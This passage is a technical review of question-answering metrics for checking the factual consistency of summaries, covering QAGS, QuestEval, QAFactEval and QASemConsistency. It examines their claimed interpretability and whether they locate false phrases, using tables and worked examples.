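Wang and colleagues call the questions and answers in QAGS "directly interpretable" and write that they "indicate which tokens of a summary are inconsistent and why". Scialom and colleagues list explainability as an important feature of QuestEval and consider it straightforward to find the important points that a summary leaves out and the places where it is inconsistent with its source. Fabbri and colleagues describe question-answering metrics as "more interpretable by their inherent decomposability", meaning that researchers can study each component separately. This is a more modest claim because it is about understanding the metric rather than the summary.

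Scialom and colleagues illustrate their claim with the article about the Buckingham Palace guard, who slipped on a manhole cover in front of tourists. QuestEval generates the question "Where was the Changing of the Guard held?" from the article and classifies it as important. The QA model then answers it from three summaries:

| Summary | Answer from the summary | Mark in the paper |
|---|---|---|
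| Correct: the guard slipped at Buckingham Palace | Buckingham Palace | Right |
| False: the guard slipped at St James's Palace | St James's Palace | Wrong |
| Incomplete: no place given | Unanswerable | Wrong |

The example illustrates the claim by making the problems with the second and third summaries easy to see, but it doesn't test the claim. The developers chose the case and knew where the error was, the question asks about that very detail, and the QA model makes no mistakes. Testing the claim would mean taking summaries whose errors aren't known in advance and counting how often readers found the errors from the answers. The incomplete summary also gets the same mark as the false one, although leaving out the place doesn't make it unfaithful.

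Surveys have repeated the claim without testing it either. Huang and colleagues write that question-answering metrics are more interpretable than entailment methods because they check individual names and phrases. The same survey calls a classifier that labels single words even more explainable. Both comparisons are based on the size of the unit a method checks, but a smaller unit doesn't help if the method picks the wrong one. Two other surveys put more weight on the component models. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) says that success depends on good questions and a strong QA system. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a QA model can answer wrongly even when the text contains the information it needs.

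### Four meanings of "explainable"

"Explainable" can mean at least four things here:

1. A person can read the steps.
2. The steps determine the score.
3. The low-scoring answers point to the wrong words in the summary.
4. The questions and answers help a person to judge or repair the summary.

A person can read the questions and answers these metrics produce, since a QG model writes ordinary sentences and an extractive QA model returns phrases from a text, but not what happens inside the models. When QAFactEval's QA model found no answer to "Who will perform two shows?" in the article about Twisted Sister, Fabbri and colleagues could only guess that the question was too general or that the article contained distracting text.

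The steps also determine the score, because QAGS defines it as the average token F1 of the 20 pairs of answers. Anyone who has the pairs can recompute the published number. Explanations of other models often don't determine the output in this way. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods that highlight the words a model supposedly relied on. Researchers have to test such highlights, for instance by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the model's output changes, whereas QAGS needs no such test.

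The questions and answers do not always show how a score was calculated. In the Buckingham Palace example, the published formula would give "St James's Palace" credit, so the mark shown in the paper is not a step in the calculation. In QAFactEval, a reader can see that LERC gave two answers a score of 0.30 but not how LERC computed that score.

A question can score low because the summary is false, but also because the question is bad, the QA model has made a mistake, or two correct answers use different words. Testing is therefore needed to tell whether low-scoring answers identify the words in a summary that are wrong. According to Kamoi and colleagues, nobody had tested this systematically before their 2022 study, which found that the metrics fail to identify those words.

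Showing that an explanation is useful to people requires another kind of evidence. Leiter and colleagues, who write mainly about machine translation, distinguish the properties of an explanation from its value in a practical task. They name faster annotation as one goal and suggest that highlighted words could show an editor what to correct. Testing this would mean giving some people the explanations and others only the texts, then comparing their speed and accuracy. Asking people whether an explanation seems convincing would not be enough because, as Leiter and colleagues point out, an explanation can convince people even if the output it supports is wrong.

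### Two examples from QAGS

Wang and colleagues show one summary that QAGS handles well and one it handles badly. The first is a machine summary of an article about a London attack in which Usman Khan stabbed several people at Fishmongers' Hall and a member of the public sprayed him with a fire extinguisher. The summary calls the attacker Faisal Khan, places the attack in a Cambridge University building and says he used the fire extinguisher as a weapon.

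The second article reports that ancient Egyptians caught wild ibises for ritual sacrifice instead of domesticating them. Scientists had collected DNA from mummified birds in six catacombs. The summary states that archaeologists used DNA samples from ancient ibises to find out whether the Egyptians had domesticated or sacrificed them. Wang and colleagues identify no error in the summary. The table adds the standard token F1 for each pair of answers.

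| Summary | Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the article | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | What did the attacker have? | a knife and a fire extinguisher | a large knife | 0.33 |
| Attack | When did the attack take place? | Friday afternoon | Friday | 0.67 |
| Attack | What is the attacker's name? | Faisal Khan | Usman Khan | 0.50 |
| Attack | Where did the attack take place? | Cambridge University building | Fishmongers' Hall | 0 |
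| Ibises | Archaeologists have used what to determine whether the birds were domesticated? | DNA samples | hatchery structures | 0 |
| Ibises | Who used DNA samples to determine whether the birds were domesticated? | Archaeologists | no answer | 0 |
| Ibises | What are archeologists using to determine whether the birds were domesticated? | DNA samples | DNA samples | 1 |
| Ibises | Where were the birds found? | ancient Egypt | six separate catacombs | 0 |

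For the attack, the answers work as the developers promise. They show that the name, place and weapon are false, and also give the correct name and place.

For the ibises, three of the four comparisons fail, each for a different reason. In one, the QA model returns an irrelevant phrase, "hatchery structures". In another, it finds no answer when asked who used the DNA, although the article describes an international team of scientists. Returning "international team of scientists" would not have helped, because it shares no words with "Archaeologists". In the third, the model answers the question about the place correctly, but token F1 doesn't account for the catacombs being in Egypt.

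On the printed questions, the summary of the attack averages 0.38 and that of the ibises 0.25, so the false summary scores higher. QAGS normally uses 20 questions, and these four may not be typical. But someone who has read both articles can see at once from the questions and answers that the ranking is wrong and why, which the averages alone don't show.

A person who hasn't read the articles would find these mismatches harder to judge. "DNA samples" against "hatchery structures" looks more like a factual error than "a knife and a fire extinguisher" against "a large knife". The only sign that it may not be one is that two slightly differently worded questions about the same fact got different answers from the same article. A reader who saw only the first question would probably conclude that the summariser had invented the DNA.

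### How often the steps go wrong

To find out how common such failures are, Wang and colleagues labelled 400 sets by hand, each consisting of a question, the answer from the article and the answer from its XSum summary. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Finding | Sets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The question is nonsensical | 35 | 8.75% |
| The question makes sense, but the summary does not answer it | 12 | 3.00% |
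| The question makes sense, but the source does not answer it | 33 | 8.25% |
| The QA model answers wrongly from the summary | 7 | 1.75% |
| The QA model answers wrongly from the source | 130 | 32.50% |
| Both answers are right, but token F1 misses the match | 32 | 8.00% |

The questions are mostly good. The source does not answer 33 of them, usually because the QG model turned an invented fact in the summary into a question, and in those cases "no answer" is the correct result.

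The main weakness is the answers from the source, which are wrong about 19 times as often as those from the summary. Answering from the source is much harder. An XSum summary is a single sentence, and the QG model builds the question out of its words, while the article is much longer and uses different wording. QAGS discards questions that the QA model can't answer from the summary, but success on this easier task is weak evidence that the model can answer them from the article. The imbalance is also a problem for readers, who will naturally assume the article's answer is correct and check the summary against it.

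These results help explain why, in the QAGS ablations, a QA model with a higher SQuAD score did not agree better with human ratings. The standard model does well on SQuAD 2.0, yet it got nearly a third of these answers wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that it does not transfer well to news articles and recommend work on better QA models.

The table does not give the share of low-scoring answers that reveal a real error, which is the figure a reader would most want. A reader can estimate it roughly if the categories don't overlap. Wrong answers from the source and missed matches account for 162 sets. Removing these, along with the nonsensical questions, the questions that the summary can't answer and the wrong answers from the summary, leaves 184 sets in which every step worked. If half of those revealed an error in the summary, a reader could trust 92 low scores, while as many as 162 would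 come from the metric's own mistakes. Some of the 130 wrong answers from the source probably concerned phrases that were false, so the low score was right by luck, but the answer still would not have helped correct the summary.

XSum is the harder of the two news datasets, and Wang and colleagues did not report the same count for CNN/DailyMail, where QAGS agrees much better with human ratings. The QA model was also a version of BERT, which dates from 2018, and newer models should make fewer mistakes. *LongSumEval* includes a human check of the questions and answers its language model produces.

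### Other inspections

Durmus and colleagues examined 100 question-answer pairs from FEQA. About 94% of the questions were mostly grammatical and suited the phrase they were meant to ask about. The QA model behaved correctly on 78%. Most of its errors, 14% of cases, involved either missing that a question had no answer or failing to find an answer that was there. Token F1 penalised correct answers in 16% of cases, mainly when the summary used different words from the article. The QA model made more mistakes on long articles.

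The 78% is better than the QAGS result, but Durmus and colleagues used a looser standard. If the summary sentence was unfaithful, they counted any wrong answer from the article as correct behaviour, because the mismatch still produced a low score. That is reasonable for scoring but not for explaining the score, because a person who wants to correct the summary needs the right answer. FEQA sometimes provides it. One summary sentence states that the footballers Dean Marney and Steven Reid could return for a match. The generated question is clumsy ("Who and Steven Reid could return for the premier league match?"), but the QA model correctly returns "Ross Wallace" from the article.

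The largest inspection was of QAEval, which tests how much of a human reference summary a machine summary covers. For *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, one of the researchers answered about 5,200 generated questions by hand, using machine summaries from a 2008 summarisation contest and from CNN/DailyMail. The table shows how well the QA model matched these answers and how it performed on SQuAD 2.0. The last two columns cover only questions that both the model and the researcher marked as answerable.

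| Data | F1 for judging answerability | Average token F1 of answers | Answers the researcher accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 | not measured |
| 2008 contest | 52.4 | 47.2 | 84.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 75.3 | 52.0 | 86.3% |

Most of the answers were right, but token F1 gave them only about half the maximum score. In one case the reference answer was "The February assassination" and the QA model returned "The killing of Lebanon's former PM Rafiq Hariri", which refers to the same event but shares only the word "the" with it. A reader would recognise many such pairs as equivalent and could ignore their low scores. Mistakes about whether a question can be answered are harder to spot, because "no answer" gives the reader nothing to compare.

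A "no answer" result is more informative with some source texts than with others. Honovich and colleagues tested Q² on chatbot replies that annotators had labelled consistent or inconsistent with a sentence from Wikipedia. For one chatbot, the QA model found no answer to 55% of the questions from inconsistent replies and 15% of those from consistent ones. For the other, the figures were 62% and 10%. Since the two groups yielded similar numbers of questions, about four out of five unanswered questions came from inconsistent replies. An unanswered question is therefore a useful warning that the reply contains an error, though not necessarily in the phrase the question asks about. The test was easier than checking a news summary, because the QA model had only a short text to search.

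### Why a noisy metric can still score well

A metric can agree fairly well with human ratings even if many of its answers are wrong, because averaging cancels much of the noise. QAEval uses about 110 questions for each summary and over 5,000 for each summarisation system. Its scores agreed with human ratings better across systems than across single summaries, and its developers suspect this is because of the number of questions. Averaging doesn't help a reader who is looking at one question, so good agreement across systems is weak evidence that any particular answer is right.

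Questions that bring a metric's scores closer to human ratings can also be harder to read. For a sentence about a man who went to court over an election, an expert wrote "Who filed a lawsuit seeking a new election?" The QG model's version began with the date of the lawsuit and the date of the planned inauguration. The QAEval researchers could understand nearly all such questions but thought that some would confuse a layperson. Yet across systems, scores based on the generated questions correlated better with human ratings than scores based on the expert's questions, by at least 0.05 (Spearman). The researchers suspect that the extra words help the QA model find the right passage. QAFactEval also did better with long questions, so a developer who tunes a metric to agree with human ratings may make its questions harder to read.

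### Debugging the metric and checking the summary

All these inspections depended on being able to read the generated questions and answers. If QAGS had returned only a number, Wang and colleagues could have found that it agreed poorly with human judgments on XSum, but not that the answers from the article were the main problem. In Leiter and colleagues' terms, the questions and answers serve the goal of diagnosing and improving a metric.

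Some of the diagnoses have led to better metrics. Honovich and colleagues replaced token F1 with an entailment model because token F1 misses some matching answers. With a cut-off of 0.5, this raised the share of chatbot replies that Q² classified correctly from 73.1% to 77.3%. The QAEval researchers had people perform individual steps of the metric. When people both answered the questions and compared the answers, the Pearson correlation with ratings rose from 0.31 to 0.58 on summaries from the 2008 contest, but barely changed on CNN/DailyMail, from 0.21 to 0.22. Both experiments covered only ten inputs, and the differences were not statistically significant. Still, as Fabbri and colleagues claim, an experiment like this is possible only with a metric whose steps people can separate.

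A person checking a summary who reads "DNA samples" and "hatchery structures" can't tell which answer is wrong without going back to the article. An extractive QA model can shorten the search because it takes its answer from a particular place in the text, and the sentence around "hatchery structures" would probably show that the phrase is irrelevant. When the model finds no answer, the person may have to read the whole article to confirm that the fact is missing. Durmus and colleagues recommend FEQA for developing summarisers but want the final evaluation to rely on people.

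Matching answers can also mislead readers into assuming that the metric checked every claim in the summary, when a false claim may never have had a question. The QAEval researchers give the example "A Turkish novelist was arrested". The answer span is the whole phrase "A Turkish novelist", so the question asks who was arrested and no question tests the novelist's nationality. Questions written by hand covered 91% of the facts that annotators had identified in a set of reference summaries when the answers were noun phrases, but 57% when the answers were only names. Automatic filters also remove some generated questions.

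## Tests of whether the answers point to the wrong words

Reading the questions and answers can show a developer where a metric goes wrong. But they help someone checking a summary find the unsupported words, a task called localisation, only if the low scores fall on the false phrases. Kamoi and colleagues tested whether they do for QuestEval and QAFactEval by comparing the score of each phrase with human labels for single words. Both metrics did worse than a program that looks up the summary's words in the article.

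### How the test worked

The labels came from two collections of machine-written news summaries. CLIFF, which Cao and Wang released in 2021, has BART and PEGASUS summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles. GD21, from *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021), has BART summaries of XSum articles. In both, people marked each unsupported word and classified the error as intrinsic or extrinsic. CLIFF has a separate label for words that need world knowledge, which Kamoi and colleagues count as extrinsic errors.

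They treated a name or noun phrase as false, and a summary as unfaithful, if it contained any marked word. They chose thresholds on half of each collection and tested on the other half. The last row of the table is the product of the figures above it.

| Test half | GD21 (XSum) | CLIFF (CNN/DailyMail) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 46 | 150 | 150 |
| Unfaithful summaries | 52.2% | 15.3% | 70.7% |
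| Phrases per summary | 7.9 | 15.3 | 5.4 |
| False phrases | 9.9% | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Number of false phrases, approximately | 36 | 44 | 228 |

The researchers ran QAFactEval in its standard form. For QuestEval, they used only the questions from the summary and the newer version 0.2.4, which averages word overlap, BERTScore and answerability. They did not test QAGS or FEQA.

To compare phrase scores with labels, the researchers first turned each score into a yes-or-no verdict. For each metric and dataset, they chose the threshold with the best F1 on the validation half, once for whole summaries and once for phrases. Precision in this F1 is the share of flagged phrases that are false, and recall is the share of false phrases that the metric flags, so it is different from token F1.

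The tests compared the metrics with two methods that use no questions. The exact-match baseline flags any noun, name, number, adjective or pronoun in the summary that does not occur in the article. Dependency-Arc Entailment (DAE) parses the summary into grammatical links between pairs of words and classifies each link as supported by the article or not. In the Leeds summary, one link joins "approved" to "Tuesday". With either method, a phrase counts as false if it contains a flagged word.

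Exact match happens to give the right result for the Leeds summary. "15" is the only word of the listed kinds missing from the source, so the program would flag only "15 million pounds". But it would miss the false date given for the death of the world's oldest person, because the article contains the same date as a date of birth. It would also wrongly flag "child" as a description of a young girl.

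### Results for summaries and for phrases

In scoring whole summaries, both question-answering metrics were substantially better than the two simpler methods on GD21, about equal to them on CLIFF's CNN/DailyMail summaries, and worse on its XSum summaries. But exact match was better than both metrics at finding the false phrases on all three datasets. Kamoi and colleagues had expected metrics that did well on summaries to do well on phrases too, because a summary's score is an average of its phrase scores.

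Filtering accounts for some of this. QAFactEval discards the questions for about 30% of phrases and QuestEval for fewer than 5%. The researchers counted phrases without a score as true, because the metric had not flagged any error in them, so any false phrase among them was a miss. When they repeated the comparison using only phrases that both metrics had scored, the metrics did better, but not well enough to be useful. The table gives the F1 values for this second comparison, with a calculated last row.

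| Method | GD21 (XSum) | CLIFF (CNN/DailyMail) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Flagging every phrase | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

The last row shows how low these values are. If a share p of the phrases is false, a program that flags all of them has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is

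F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

QuestEval is never more than 0.02 above this, using the shares of false phrases in the full test sets, which may differ a little from the shares among the scored phrases. QAFactEval does somewhat better, by 0.03 to 0.09. It scores lower than exact match, and the difference is statistically significant on both parts of CLIFF but not on GD21, which has only about 36 false phrases.

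The question-answering metrics did not reach high precision at any threshold, so an editor couldn't avoid the problem by looking only at the lowest scores.

The comparison also favors the metrics by ignoring errors outside names and noun phrases. Between 24.5% and 28.9% of the false words fall outside these phrases, and no answer span covers them. About half of these words are prepositions and verbs. Another 13% to 21% are punctuation marks, which matter less. In one GD21 summary, about a flood at a Derbyshire theme park, the marked words include "have caused", "forcing" and "to close for". These errors are in how the summary connects events, so scores for noun phrases cannot show them.

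### Inherited errors

Kamoi and colleagues trace much of the failure to the wording of the questions. In one of their examples, a collector writes an article about exhibiting matchbox labels. The machine summary reads "For the past 15 years, I have been collecting matchbox labels", but the article does not mention 15 years. The QA model finds no answer in the article when asked how long the writer has been collecting, so the metric correctly flags the invented period. But the question for the true phrase "matchbox labels" is "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article doesn't answer this either, so the metric also flags the true phrase.

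The 15 years in the second question are an inherited error, and the QA model is right to find no answer.

With long questions and token F1, the same thing can happen to every true phrase in the Leeds summary with the false cost:

| Phrase | Question | Answer in the source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds council | Who approved a bridge costing 15 million pounds on Tuesday? | None | 0 |
| a bridge | What costing 15 million pounds did Leeds council approve on Tuesday? | None | 0 |
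| Tuesday | When did Leeds council approve a bridge costing 15 million pounds? | None | 0 |
| 15 million pounds | How much will the bridge that Leeds council approved on Tuesday cost? | 12 million pounds | 0.67 |

The average score is 0.17, which is suitably low for a summary with a false figure. But the three true phrases score 0, while the cost, the only false phrase, scores highest. A reader who relied on the individual scores would accept the cost and doubt true phrases such as the date.

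This reversal follows from how the questions are built. A question can't contain its own answer, so the question about the cost is the only one that can't include the false cost. If a summary has a single false phrase, that phrase can therefore lower only the scores of true phrases, by appearing in their questions. Comparing answers better would not fix the ranking, because LERC seems to give even a completely wrong answer about 0.20, which is still more than the 0 for an unanswered question. When the false phrase is an invented detail, such as the 15 years, its question gets no answer either, so true and false phrases tie for the lowest score.

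Inherited errors don't harm the score for the whole summary. They occur only in unfaithful summaries, so the extra zeros lower scores that should be low anyway. The long questions that improve QAFactEval's agreement with human labels therefore make it worse at locating the error.

To see how common inheritance is, Kamoi and colleagues counted the questions that copied at least one word marked as false. They also checked how often each metric cleared a true phrase (correctly classified it as true). All figures in the table are percentages. The first two columns of figures cover only questions from unfaithful summaries, and the last three cover true phrases from all summaries.

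| Metric and dataset | Questions inheriting an extrinsic error | Questions inheriting only intrinsic errors | True phrases cleared: extrinsic error inherited | True phrases cleared: only intrinsic inherited | True phrases cleared: nothing inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval, GD21 | 19.2 | 25.7 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 15.5 |
| QuestEval, CLIFF CNN/DailyMail | 9.1 | 17.3 | 93.9 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| QuestEval, CLIFF XSum | 44.8 | 3.6 | 30.5 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
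| QAFactEval, GD21 | 39.1 | 48.9 | 7.7 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| QAFactEval, CLIFF CNN/DailyMail | 11.1 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 82.0 | 92.8 |
| QAFactEval, CLIFF XSum | 93.1 | 6.0 | 63.8 | 40.0 | 65.4 |

On CLIFF's XSum summaries, 93.1% of QAFactEval's questions inherit an extrinsic error, compared with 44.8% of QuestEval's. This is probably because QAFactEval's questions are 40% to 60% longer on average. XSum summaries are also a single sentence, so a long question repeats most of the summary. The counting rule is strict. A question that copies only a wrongly used preposition counts as inheriting an error, even if the preposition would barely affect the QA model's answer.

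In every row, the metric marks true phrases as correct most often when the question inherits no error from the summary. Some of the differences are large. When the question inherits an extrinsic error, the share of true phrases marked as correct falls from 92.8% to 65.4% for QAFactEval on CNN/DailyMail, and from 56.0% to 30.5% for QuestEval on CLIFF's XSum summaries.

### What inheritance leaves unexplained

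The effect is much weaker where inheritance is most common. On CLIFF's XSum summaries, QAFactEval cleared 63.8% of true phrases whose questions had inherited an extrinsic error and 65.4% of those whose questions had inherited no error, a difference of 1.6 points. About a third of the true phrases failed even when their questions had inherited no error, so something other than inheritance must be producing most of these false alarms.

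The two groups also differ in more than the wording of their questions. In unfaithful XSum summaries, 99.1% of QAFactEval's questions inherit some error, so nearly all the clean questions must come from faithful summaries. Those summaries may be easier to check for other reasons, such as staying closer to the article's wording. A controlled test would ask about the same true phrase with and without the false detail in the question.

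QuestEval's results on GD21 are even harder to attribute to inheritance, because it cleared only 15.5% of true phrases when the question had inherited nothing. The researchers' choice of thresholds partly explains this. If a score carries no information about which phrases are false, flagging more phrases raises recall without lowering precision, so the threshold with the best F1 is the one that flags everything. QuestEval came close to flagging everything on GD21, and its F1 there, 0.19, is about what flagging everything would give. The 15.5% is therefore a sign that QuestEval's scores barely separate true from false phrases on this dataset, not that the QA model failed on 85% of the clean questions.

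One likely reason for the poor separation is how version 0.2.4 grades answers. It gives the false cost in the Leeds summary at least 0.78, and a true phrase worded differently could easily score lower. This would make true and false phrases harder to tell apart by their scores, whatever the questions contained. Kamoi and colleagues did not test the grading separately.

CNN/DailyMail provides better evidence that questions inherit errors from summaries. When the researchers left out the phrases that the filters had discarded, most of QAFactEval's improvement came from the summaries with fewer errors, which have fewer errors to pass on to their questions.

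QA models do not always reject a question that contains a false detail. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) shows a QAFactEval question about a footballer that begins "What league did he miss since 2006" and goes on to mention an emotional goal and a comparison with the World Cup. Much of that is wrong, but the QA model still picked "the Premier League" from the article. The paper concludes that QAFactEval can miss an error when a summary wrongly links phrases that each occur in the article.

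A long question can therefore fail in two ways when it repeats a false detail from the summary. If the detail affects the QA model's answer, the metric marks a true phrase as unsupported. If the model ignores the detail, the true phrase passes, but the question doesn't reveal the error in the summary. The second failure may be why so many of QAFactEval's true phrases on XSum passed even though their questions contained false details.

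### Questions written by people

Shorter questions have less room for false details, but they may have several correct answers in a long article. Kamoi and colleagues illustrate this with a summary in which heavy rain caused flash flooding in Cambridgeshire in the early hours of Friday. The article supports the place but not the detail about Friday, and it also mentions bad weather in Norfolk and Lincolnshire.

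| Question about "Cambridgeshire" | Answer from the article | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Where was there heavy rain? | Norfolk and Lincolnshire | True phrase flagged |
| Where has heavy rain caused flash flooding? | Cambridgeshire | True phrase cleared |
| Where has heavy rain caused flash flooding in the early hours of Friday? | None | True phrase flagged |

The first question is clear enough to someone who has read only the summary, where Cambridgeshire is the only place name. It becomes ambiguous only when a model tries to answer it from the article. Picking the middle question requires knowing that the article mentions other rainy places and that the detail about Friday is false, which is what the metric is supposed to detect.

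To test whether better questions would help, the researchers wrote their own and put them into QAFactEval in place of the generated ones. They used 150 CLIFF summaries, 120 from XSum and 30 unfaithful ones from CNN/DailyMail, with half set aside for choosing thresholds. For 793 phrases they wrote 2,186 questions of three kinds:

- The shortest question that lets a person identify the right phrase in the summary. For "a new hospital" in a summary about building plans in Somerset, it was "What does the plan propose to build?"
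- The longest reasonable question, often containing almost a whole summary sentence. Here it added that the government had given the plan a £3m boost.
- Questions of intermediate length, where there was room for any. This one mentioned a boost but not the amount or the government.

As expected, longer questions inherited more errors. QAFactEval was no better at finding false phrases with human-written questions of any of the three lengths than with the questions it generated itself. Because people wrote the questions, bad grammar and invented details can't explain the result. However, the writers saw QAFactEval's questions while they worked and often wrote the longest questions by correcting them, so the longest questions were less independent of the metric than the others.

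The researchers also tried choosing the question for each phrase with hindsight, keeping the highest-scoring question if the phrase was true and the lowest-scoring one if it was false. This improved the results significantly, so they infer that most phrases have a question of the right length, although nobody can pick it out in advance.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because choosing with hindsight would help even if the scores were meaningless. Suppose every phrase had three questions and every score was random. The true phrase would rank below the false one only if its highest score was lower than the false phrase's lowest. The chance of that is 1 in 20, so random scores would put the true phrase first 95% of the time. The real experiment had just under three questions per phrase. Scores for the same phrase are not independent, so the boost from hindsight would be smaller, but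 it could still be large. The failure of all three fixed lengths is more informative.

### Whether the problem is fundamental

Kamoi and colleagues conclude that the question-answering approach has "fundamental issues" with localisation that stronger QG and QA models alone can't solve. Part of this conclusion follows from logic and does not depend on their data. If a question contains a false detail, a perfect QA model will find no answer in the source, and a metric that scores this as 0 will mark a true phrase as unfaithful. Even a perfect QG model can't prevent this unless the false details have already been identified.

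The argument applies to metrics that ask one fixed question at a time and read each score on its own, as QAFactEval does. It may not apply to other designs. After finding no answer to "When did Leeds council approve a bridge costing 15 million pounds?", a program could remove one detail at a time and ask again. Without the cost, the answer from the source is "Tuesday", which would point to the cost as the problem. A QA model could also be allowed to reply that the question is based on a false figure, instead of choosing between a phrase from the article and no answer. Both changes would require extra computation or a different kind of model, and the experiments tested neither.

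The evidence on how badly the metrics do in practice is more limited. It comes from English news summaries with roughly 300 false phrases in total, three-quarters of them in one dataset. The researchers accept that summaries of dialogue or stories may contain quite different errors, but they expect the basic problem to persist with newer summarisers.

The experiment with human questions also kept the rest of QAFactEval unchanged, including its QA model, Electra-large, which is much weaker than current language models. The researchers considered having people answer the questions but found the task ill-defined when a question contained an invented detail. They also relied on Fabbri and colleagues' finding that the choice of QA model matters little. However, that ablation still used Electra-large to determine whether questions were answerable, so the effect of using a much better model for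 that step is still unknown.

A better QA model should cause fewer of the false alarms that occur without an inherited error, which affect about a third of true phrases in CLIFF's XSum summaries. It could also cause more false alarms from inherited errors, because it would overlook false details less often. Running the public, human-written questions through a current language model would measure both effects.

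### The argument for using entailment instead

Kamoi and colleagues recommend that developers favour entailment models, arguing that the successful question-answering metrics already do something similar. For example, the question "When did Leeds council approve a bridge costing 15 million pounds?" and the answer "Tuesday" together contain everything in the summary sentence, so checking whether the source supports that answer is close to checking whether it supports the sentence. The metric must then compare two answers, which can introduce another error. The extra steps would be worthwhile if they showed which words were false, but on this evidence they don't.

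The first part of the argument is persuasive for long questions. It applies less to a short question such as "How much does the bridge cost?", which isolates one fact and whose answer can supply the correct figure, while an entailment model gives only a probability. However, the shorter human-written questions were no better at localisation, so this advantage did not show up in the scores.

DAE's results support the recommendation only in part. On CLIFF's XSum summaries it had an F1 of 0.78, far above QAFactEval's 0.49, and its results for phrases matched its results for summaries more closely. But the tested version had been trained on Maynez and colleagues' human labels for other XSum summaries, while neither question-answering metric had been trained on labelled summaries of this kind. On CNN/DailyMail its F1 fell to 0.20, significantly below exact match. Goyal and Durrett, two of the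 three researchers, had developed both DAE and GD21. This doesn't affect the main comparison, in which a plain word lookup beat the question-answering metrics.

Many entailment methods only try to identify which sentence contains an error, and question answering is competitive at that level. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* compared QAFactEval and the untrained version of SummaC with crowdworkers' verdicts on single sentences. QAFactEval had an AUC of 0.85 and SummaC 0.82. At the threshold used in the paper, QAFactEval accepted 71% of the error-free sentences and SummaC 58%. SummaC tends to reject a statement whose support is spread over several source sentences, while QAFactEval can find the answers to its questions in different places.

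SummaC detected some errors that QAFactEval missed. One sentence praised the goalkeeper Manuel Neuer and falsely described his team as "coming close to scoring several times". QAFactEval generated three questions about the sentence, but none were about the chances to score.

Outside news, neither approach has a clear advantage. *Reference Matters* (2023) tested four metrics, including QuestEval and DAE, on dialogue summaries with factual errors and on corrected versions of them. None scored the corrected versions significantly higher. The test concerned whole summaries, but a metric whose score doesn't improve when an error is removed is unlikely to be good at locating that error.

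Newer checkers that judge support without asking questions can overestimate how many summaries are faulty. *Verify with Caution* reports that human annotators labeled 12.0% of Llama-2-13B's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles as faulty. Two versions of the trained checker MiniCheck estimated the share at 31.6% and 36.8%, and GPT-4-turbo estimated it at 14.7%.

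## Smaller question-answer pairs checked by entailment

Kamoi and colleagues showed that the older metrics locate errors badly partly because their questions repeat the summary's mistakes. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, January 2026) keeps the questions but makes them much shorter. Its method, QASemConsistency, checks whether the source entails each question and its answer taken together, instead of having a QA model answer the question from the source.

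### One question for each relation

A predicate is a word that names an event or a state, usually a verb. Its arguments are the phrases that fill the roles in that event, such as who did it, to what and when. In "Mary bought a book yesterday", the predicate is "bought" and the arguments are "Mary", "a book" and "yesterday". A tradition in linguistics that goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson writes such a sentence as a claim that an event e exists, with a separate condition for each role:

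∃e [ Buying(e) ∧ Agent(e, Mary) ∧ Theme(e, book) ∧ Time(e, yesterday) ]

In words, there was a buying, Mary did it, the thing bought was a book, and it happened yesterday. QASemConsistency expresses each role as a question and answer that anyone can read:

- Agent: "Who bought something?", answered by "Mary"
- Theme: "What did someone buy?", answered by "a book"
- Time: "When did someone buy something?", answered by "yesterday"

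Each pair covers one relation between the predicate and an argument, with "someone" and "something" standing in for the other arguments. A parser, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, generates the pairs for verbs and nouns that name events, such as "death". Gemini Flash, a language model, generates them for sentences built on "is", such as "John is a musician". A person or a model then checks whether the source supports each pair, and the score is the share of supported pairs.

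For the Leeds summary with the false cost, the pairs might be:

| Question | Answer | Does the source support the pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved something? | Leeds council | Yes |
| What did someone approve? | a bridge | Yes |
| When did someone approve something? | Tuesday | Yes |
| What cost something? | a bridge | Yes |
| How much did something cost? | 15 million pounds | No |

The score is 4/5, and the only rejected pair is about the cost. With the long questions in the previous section, the three true phrases scored 0 and the false cost scored highest.

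### What short questions leave out

A short question repeats fewer of the summary's errors because the predicate is usually the only word it takes from the summary. If the summary's verb were "rejected", the source would support none of the three pairs about the council's decision on the bridge. This improves on the older metrics, which can easily miss a false verb.

The answers can still be long, however. A parser might give "a bridge costing 15 million pounds" as the thing approved. That pair would then inherit the false cost through its answer rather than its question, so it would fail too, and the score would drop to 3/5.

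Short questions also lose information about which facts belong together. In the formula, the same e appears in every condition, so Mary, the book and yesterday all belong to one event. Suppose an article reports that Leeds approved a bridge and York approved a tunnel, and the summary states that Leeds approved a tunnel. The pairs are "Who approved something? Leeds" and "What did someone approve? A tunnel". The article supports each pair by itself, so the false summary could score 1.

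Human annotators might avoid this mistake because they see the summary next to each pair and can take "someone" to mean Leeds. Cattan and colleagues' prompt for language models includes the article and the pair but not the summary. In the prompt's worked example, the article reports that Real Madrid beat PSG in the Champions League final. The model should accept that "someone" won the Champions League, because Real Madrid did, and reject PSG as the winner. This rule locates the error correctly when a summary names the wrong winner, but it would also lead the model to accept the tunnel.

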